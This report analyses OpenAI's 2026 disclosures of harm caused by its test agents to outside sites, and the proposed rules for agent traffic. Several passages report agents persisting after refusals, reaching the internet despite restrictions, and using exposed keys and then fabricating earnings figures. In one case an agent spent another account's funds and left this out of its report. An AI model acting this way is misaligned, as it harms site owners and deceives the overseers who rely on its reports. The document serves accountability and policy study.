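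OpenAI still ranks Hugging Face as the most severe case in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the running page where it posts its findings. The company stresses that a notice does not mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system. The affected sites include some run by governments, universities and public agencies, because agents doing research tend to look for authoritative sources. For example, OpenAI found no compromise at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, although agents had reposted public information from the commission's site elsewhere.

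OpenAI's view that most cases were minor fits the public records, in which outside researchers found that nearly all the attempted attacks failed. But OpenAI measures severity as a security team would, by what the agents broke into or read. Agent spam will nearly always rank low on that scale, even at a site where one volunteer spent hours removing it.

Outsiders can't test the judgement case by case, because OpenAI has not named most of the organisations. *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, on the Romanian site Gândul, cites a BBC report that some asked for confidentiality. OpenAI leaves each one to decide whether and when to go public. Some may conclude that the agents read only public material, while others may want to repair a flaw first. Leaving them that choice is a good reason to withhold names but a much weaker reason to withhold dates. A list giving the month, category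 and kind of organisation for each notice would let volunteers compare it with their own finds without exposing anybody.

### The 53 images

On 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the links were not publicly listed and that the images came from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." It would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

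Before training, OpenAI removes account details from user data and filters out names and contact details, and it says it cannot link the images back to accounts. This protects users, but it also prevents OpenAI from telling the owners of the 53 uploaded images what happened. OpenAI could approach only the hosting companies, which had received files they never asked for, and with their help it has removed most of the images.

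### The price of looking back

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI's review of its 50 petabytes of records goes back to November 2025. Zahn describes a broad search followed by three rounds of AI review, after which human investigators examine what is left. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, and OpenAI puts its cost at more than half a million dollars a day.

That is about 3 dollars per chip per hour, so the figure probably covers computing but not the investigators' salaries. At that rate, three months would cost 45 million dollars. One day's spending, divided among 100 notified organisations, would give each of them 5,000 dollars, far more than the DseWiki moderator's time was worth by any reasonable estimate. But the money pays for finding cases, and none of it goes to the people who cleaned up after them.

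Much of the expense comes from searching months after the event. OpenAI disclosed a case on 20 September in which an agent in a restricted environment used the internet's address-lookup system to contact an outside chatbot. According to The Indian Express, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, told the newspaper that companies should watch for "persistence past a refusal", meaning that an agent tries another way in after a site has denied it access. The Medicare agent did this. A developer that checked for this pattern while agents were running could warn the site the same day and would have much less to search afterwards.

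OpenAI concedes that the agents sometimes lacked "the ideal restrictions", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Since it sometimes ran them without those restrictions, it can hardly present the cost of the search as a favour to the sites.

### The promised framework

OpenAI called for a standard on 5 September and published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, eleven days later. The framework is voluntary and applies only to OpenAI, though the company hopes others will adopt something similar.

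Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notices to third parties, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the DseWiki case probably would have too.

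So the deadlines apply mainly to cases that harmed nobody outside OpenAI. A private notice to the site's owner could have its own deadline, because the reasons for delaying publication don't apply to it. Those reasons are that complex investigations take longer and that publishing too early could expose a weakness on someone else's site. The Hugging Face case was as complicated as any of these, and OpenAI notified the company in a day.

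Any employee's right to flag a case could still matter. Nolan (2026) recounts that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks, and the framework would have given them a way to report it. Technical staff decide whether a flagged case becomes public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A published report describes what happened, any harm and how the company found out.

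OpenAI released six such reports with the framework. In one, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, used them without authorisation, failed to get the figures and made them up. In another, agents told to use only local files shared their work through a public file host. One case dates from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so OpenAI took about eleven months to publish it. The company acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and warned readers not to infer from six cases how often such incidents happen.

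### What the law already requires

OpenAI had signed up to one reporting standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025. Once a developer becomes aware of an incident, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The report goes to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, but not to the public or the owner of an affected site.

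DseWiki fits neither category well. The agents posted through a function that the wiki offered to everyone, and their attempts to plant code failed, so it is hard to find a serious breach. The moderator lost hours of work, which is a real loss but hardly serious harm to property. The code's categories are designed for a single large harm, whereas agents tend to do small harms at many sites. If 200 sites each lost five hours, the total would be 1,000 hours, but a regulator would not call the loss at any one site serious.

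The Medicare case fits better, because an agent reached non-public files and wrote to a server. If it counted as a serious breach, the five-day reporting deadline would have passed around 20 August, three weeks before the email to Australia. Even then, the report would have gone to EU authorities, not the Australian government.

If the time runs from awareness, someone also has to decide whose awareness counts. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, but the leaders responding to the July failure did not know about it. A rule that counts only what senior staff know favours companies where such news reaches them slowly.

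American law is narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but it ties that term to death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external reporting among its responses to critical safety incidents, and the company says it is also working on proposals for reporting misalignment to the US government. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a law would have helped Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, but might not have helped DseWiki unless it counted unwanted posting as a breach.

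### Other developers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, but did not identify the organisations. A Meta model reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

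When an outside firm tests a developer's model, it is less clear who should notify the owner of an affected site. In August OpenAI described an incident at one such firm, Irregular, where a misconfiguration gave an OpenAI model internet access. The model exploited a basic weakness in a website, then found credentials and used them to operate the same site. Irregular paused the tests, and OpenAI says the affected parties have received notice. Models from other developers were involved in related incidents in the same test environment. Irregular ran the tests and had the records, so it could give notice fastest, but the site's owner had probably never heard of it. A developer could settle this in its contract by requiring the tester to notify the owner within a fixed time and copy the developer.

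Bot Mutiny reports that the Wikimedia Foundation said in an October statement that AI systems should, at a minimum, let non-profit site owners easily identify them and choose how they interact with a site. If OpenAI's test agents had signed their requests as its ChatGPT agent does, a site that recorded the signatures could have found the visits in its own logs without waiting for an email.

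## Which rules for agent traffic have been proposed, and would they shift the cost?

An operator who sends an agent to a website pays for the model's computation. The site owner pays for the servers that handle the agent's requests and for anyone who has to clean up afterward, so the operator has no financial reason to consider those costs.

Suppose one more database query would be worth 0.2 cents to an operator. The operator would spend 0.1 cents on the computation behind it, and the site would spend 0.3 cents answering it. The operator sends the query because it is worth more than the 0.1 cents the operator pays, even though the total cost to both sides is 0.4 cents. If the operator also had to pay the site's 0.3 cents, it would not send the query. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality, and it leads to too much of the activity that causes it.

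The gap between the operator's cost and the site's is much wider for posts. If a post also costs the operator 0.1 cents, and a moderator whose time is worth $25 an hour spends a minute on it, the site loses about 42 cents, more than 400 times as much.

Site owners long put up with search engines' crawlers because search engines sent them visitors. That return has shrunk, and an agent answering test questions sends no visitors. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) cites Cloudflare data in which Google crawled 2 pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025.

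Strict liability would make developers pay through the courts, and with reporting duties, owners would at least learn of their losses. The proposals below are meant to limit the traffic beforehand, charge for it, or make it easier to refuse.

### A permission file for agents

Robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch, but it can't express a rule such as "agents may reply but may not open accounts". Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, for such rules. The file has four parts: basic facts about the file, rules for particular page elements, plain-language guidelines, and links to any API the owner would prefer agents to use. Only the first two are required.

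A rule for page elements allows or forbids an action, such as reading, clicking or submitting a form, on the elements it names. Some rules add a condition, such as a rate limit or a person's confirmation. The guidelines cover behaviour that the site owner can't tie to a single button, such as sending unsolicited messages to members.

Suppose a gardening forum lets agents click "Post" at most ten times an hour and asks them to put "_bot" at the end of their usernames. An agent that wants to announce a seed swap would proceed like this:

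1. The agent's software fetches the file from a fixed location on the forum. A single page can also link to its own version, which overrides the general one.
2. The software adds the username guideline to the model's prompt, and the model signs up as "rosa_bot".
3. The model produces a call to click "Post". The software that controls the browser finds the rule for that button, counts nine clicks in the past hour and makes the tenth.
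4. When the model tries an eleventh click, the software refuses, and nothing reaches the forum.

The limit in steps 3 and 4 holds whatever the model generates, but the username depends on the model following its prompt. Imperial and colleagues found that agents seldom look for a site's rules themselves, so building the check into the browser software also helps.

Marro and colleagues call the file "non-enforceable by design", since nothing stops an agent from ignoring it. They expect makers of popular agent software to have their agents check the file by default, because agents that comply should run into fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. Sites could then focus on blocking agents that break the rules. They have written a software library that reads the file and a tool that generates one from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account".

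The file has other weaknesses. A hostile site could use the plain-language part for prompt injection, so the paper advises developers to treat it as untrusted text. Sites funded by advertising have little reason to invite agents at all. Limits may also fail when many agents use the same site. If each agent's browser counts only its own clicks, 3,700 agents could together post 37,000 times an hour.

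On 30 October, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised publishers a single instruction for keeping their content out of AI training, according to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*. Microsoft will apply it from February 2027 and Google sometime that year. The instruction doesn't stop bots from visiting for other purposes, so it doesn't affect agents.

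Site owners also have little say over the technical standards that agents use. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that the founding members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the main protocols connecting agents to outside services, are all large technology companies. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* warns that the result could be unfair if the rules aim only to make agents' activity frictionless.

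### Letting customers' agents in

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison and colleagues argue that sites now use old anti-bot rules, often secretly, against agents that people have a good reason to send. As a remedy, they propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

The paper defends delegation, a person's right to send an agent in their place, by comparing the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, because blocking the relative blocks the patient. Sites can stop customers from lending a login to a friend, but the paper argues that this is different because the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to buy, while the agent gets nothing for itself. That is true of the agent but less so of the company that sells it, which may compete with the site.

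Transparency rules would require sites to disclose which agents they admit or block, and why. Agents would have to identify themselves and whoever authorised them, though on sites that people can use anonymously, an agent could prove that someone had authorised it without naming the person. Agents would also have to stay within their task, so one that collected training data for its developer while doing it would break the rules.

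The third principle limits the site's power to refuse. A restriction has to serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that works, and do less harm than it prevents. Server load, fraud, privacy and the protection of spaces meant for people count as good reasons. Keeping out a competitor does not count, and protecting advertising income may not either.

Under the paper's proposal, US regulators and legislators would put this into practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat it as deception when a site advertises open access but secretly slows its customers' agents. The FTC probably couldn't create a general right of access on its own, so that would need legislation. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which the paper describes as close to its own ideas.

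The obvious objection is cost, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Pattison and colleagues reply that their proposal would let a site restrict agents to control its costs and would not protect training scrapers. By one estimate, training scrapers at their 2025 peak produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user agents.

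The paper also accepts Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers. But requiring evidence of harm makes more work for the site owner. A large shop has lawyers to write the justification, whereas the DseWiki moderator was busy deleting pages. The paper reduces this work somewhat by accepting safety tests as evidence, so a site can act before agents do damage.

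The DseWiki agents would have broken the delegation principle in any case, since they went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

### Names that a site can check

Both of these proposals work better if a site can tell who operates an agent. Signatures can already show which company's key signed a request, but they usually don't identify the operator. A register could give each agent an identifier linked to a record of its operator, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A site could then refuse agents without an identifier and send complaints to whoever keeps the records.

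The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products, using public information and emails with developers. A site owner could use it to look up a product's safety features, but not to find out who was running the agent that had just edited a page.

An identifier is useful only if others can't copy it. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes Wikimedia Foundation engineer Giuseppe Lavagetto on an "impersonators problem", in which most of the traffic labelled as coming from the bots of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta came from various cloud providers. A site that billed companies based on these labels would mostly bill the wrong ones.

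A register also can't identify an operator who never signs up. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer could leave the identifier out, and the agent would look like an ordinary visitor. Making identifiers compulsory for all automated visitors would close that gap, but it would also end the anonymous price checks and research that engineers defended in Montréal.

The Wikimedia Foundation demands, at minimum, that non-profit site owners can easily identify AI systems and choose how to deal with them. Meeting this demand would not require a public record of operators. If OpenAI's test traffic had carried a clear and reliable label, the DseWiki moderator could have blocked all of it with one rule instead of deleting pages one at a time.

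The developer would have to add that label, because agents already getting round restrictions might leave it off. Willison inferred that the agents' web traffic passed through a filter run by OpenAI. If so, the filter would be a suitable place to add the label. Requests sent through a scanner or an archive would still lose it.

### Paying for access

The Wikimedia Foundation already charges some large users through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service launched in 2021 that sells companies a structured feed of data from the Foundation's projects. The service brought in 8.3 million dollars in the 2024–25 financial year, or 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. Its customers include most of the major AI developers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

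Even if OpenAI had been a customer, its test agents could have kept using the free services unless someone directed them to the paid feed. The feed helps a company that knows it needs Wikimedia's data in bulk, but an agent looking for one figure will probably use whatever source it finds first.

Khattar and Kostakis want to go beyond voluntary contracts with a "commons levy", a charge on heavy commercial use of shared resources such as Wikipedia. They worry that a site might come to depend on the companies it charges, so they would cap the share of its budget that any one company or industry can provide. They would also give the community oversight of the terms, since secret deals with a few firms could turn a shared resource into a private one. The Foundation gets only 4 per cent of its revenue from AI customers, so it is far from depending on them, and donors still pay for most of what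 it does.

Other sites have had mixed results. Reddit reached licensing agreements with Google, OpenAI and others, but questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from 200,000 a month in 2014 to 50,000, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. That decline leaves Stack Overflow with less new content to sell.

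Sites could charge per request without signing a contract with each company. The web's designers reserved an error code for this, 402 ("Payment Required"), in 1992, but it never caught on. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl now uses the idea. When a crawler that Cloudflare recognises requests a page, the site replies that payment is due. The crawler gets the page if it proves its identity and agrees to the price, and an intermediary handles the payment. Publishers can also set charges through the Really Simple Licensing standard.

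Pattison and colleagues think agents could make small payments practical. People rarely want to stop and decide whether a page is worth half a cent, but an agent could decide for them.

A flat charge per request would not match the costs of the 2026 cases well, however. At 0.1 cents a request, OpenAI would have paid 13 dollars for the 13,000 edits in DseWiki's worst week, while the 217 hours needed to check them would have been worth about 5,400 dollars. The 300,000 queries to the Wikidata Query Service would have cost 300 dollars, regardless of how much processor time each one used. The charge would have to depend on processor time for queries and, for posts, on the time a person needs to check them. The 42 cents a post needed to cover the checking at DseWiki would drive away human newcomers unless the site could tell them from agents.

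Per-request charging also works only on visitors that the site can recognise. The impersonators Lavagetto described have no reason to pay, and a small site may lack the means to collect payment.

### What a developer could do at its own end

The Wikimedia Foundation also says that companies that release and profit from agents must directly help prevent and repair the damage. It doesn't say how, but the 2026 cases suggest four measures.

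The developer could limit the traffic its agents send. It can count all their requests together, while a site sees them coming from hundreds of unrelated addresses. If the developer had allowed only one request at a time to any one site across all its agents, and each Wikidata query took ten seconds, the agents could have sent at most about 34,000 queries during the May outage, which lasted nearly 95 hours. Without the limit, they could have sent 300,000. The developer would bear the burden of the limit through slower runs.

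A limit like that would not have saved DseWiki, where even the worst week averaged one edit every 47 seconds. An alarm that alerted staff when a large group of agents began using an unexpected site might have saved it. It could also have drawn attention to urlquery, which received thousands of agents' requests from mid-April.

Limits and alarms don't work on traffic that bypasses them. OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of its training environments, but the agents reached the internet anyway by exploiting the company's research infrastructure.

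The developer could also test its agents on copies of websites. It would download the pages once and answer the agents' requests from its own machines, so a stray post would change only the copy. This works especially well for questions with fixed answers, such as the one about school counsellors that probably sent agents to the US Department of Education's site. For tasks that involve posting or buying, the developer could build imitation sites, as Wang and colleagues did. But copies go out of date, and a developer still has to find out at some point how a model behaves on the live web.

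Testing an agent in an environment shared with strangers is less safe than testing it in a private copy. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* describes an agent that had to set up a program on a practice version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where the money is worthless. It had no funds, so it searched for publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and spent the balance of someone else's account. It questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical but left the matter out of its final report. OpenAI says it has since added safeguards against live internet access in such cases and now checks agents' traffic for signs of misalignment.

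A third measure is to provide a contact who can stop the agents. According to Willison's timeline, the DseWiki moderator first cleaned up on 2 June, two weeks before the main surge. If the moderator had known whom to write to, and somebody had answered, most of the edits could have been prevented. But the posts looked like spam, so the moderator would first have needed a label showing whose agents had written them.

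Developers also need contacts at the sites. Kenst (2026), in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, describes an email from OpenAI about a model that had used an exposed key for Mailinator, an email service. Kenst did not own the key, but he had done public relations work with developers for Mailinator, and OpenAI thought he might know whom to tell. He passed the report on and thought the company had done well. Using public information to find a contact was sensible, but it would not work for a wiki whose owner has left none.

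The last measure is a clean-up fund, which would extend the idea of a levy on ordinary use to cover damage. Developers would pay in according to how much their agents use the web, and site owners could claim a fixed sum without proving fault. Paying 200 sites 500 dollars each would take 100,000 dollars, a fifth of what OpenAI says it spends on its investigation each day. The fund would compensate people whose losses are too small for a court case.

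The fund would need some way to reject false claims, and owners could claim only if they knew that agents had visited. Careful developers would also subsidise careless ones unless contributions rose with each incident. A standing fund would still be more dependable than donations after a disaster. Khattar and Kostakis give the example of OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet relies on. It was receiving about 2,000 dollars a year in donations when a serious flaw was revealed in 2014, and the emergency money that followed soon stopped.

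### The proposals against four cases

The mailbox sign-up is the least certain of the four cases below. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that agents set up temporary inboxes and private urlquery accounts. The investigators, from Asymmetric Security, mention only "attempts" to create accounts, as quoted in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). The main harm is that private accounts would have hidden the agents' scans, though the investigators could not establish that this was the aim.

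The table shows how each rule would have worked if it had been in force and the developer or operator had tried to follow it. "Prevented" means the rule would have stopped most of the harm, and "traced" means it would only have helped show who was responsible.

| Rule | DseWiki posts | Wikimedia load | Mailbox sign-up | TomWikiAssist | Who then pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented, if the agent's software read it | Site owner |
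| Common opt-out from AI training | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Site owner |
| Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction | Prevented after 2 June | Prevented, once the site showed the load | Traced | Prevented | Site owner, for showing harm |
| Register of agents | Traced | Traced | Traced | Traced | Operator for registering, site owner for clean-up |
| Wikimedia's demand: easy to identify and refuse | Prevented after 2 June | Prevented | Prevented, if urlquery refused agents | Prevented | Developer or operator for labelling, site owner for blocking |
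| Wikimedia Enterprise | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Donors, with some help from customers |
| Charge per request | Nothing | Prevented in part | Nothing | Nothing | Operator for pages, site owner for people's time |
| Limits and alarms on outgoing traffic | Prevented by an alarm | Prevented | Prevented by an alarm | Nothing | Developer |
| Reachable contact | Prevented, if the moderator knew whose agents they were | Traced | Nothing | Traced | Developer for staff, site owner for any clean-up |
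| Testing on copies | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Developer |
| Clean-up fund | Nothing, but pays for the hours | Nothing, but pays for repairs | Nothing | Nothing, unless the operator or model's developer paid in | Contributing developers |

"Prevented" in the Wikimedia column refers to the load from OpenAI's agents, which may not have caused the outage.

The permission file works poorly in the first three cases, for different reasons. The DseWiki agents were already getting around a ban on posting. Much of Wikimedia's traffic went to its APIs and query service, which have no buttons to press. The agents that used a disposable mailbox opened it in urlquery's browser, where a check inside their own software would not have applied.

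If agents carried a label, Wikimedia's demand would let urlquery turn them all away. But under the three principles, urlquery would first have to show that they had done it some harm, and one attempted registration would hardly count as harm.

Testing on copies would not have prevented the TomWikiAssist case, because Bryan Jacobs wanted his agent to write for the real Wikipedia. If the agent had been labelled from its first edit, editors could have refused it before reviewing any of its articles. Jacobs would then have had to spend his own time applying for approval.
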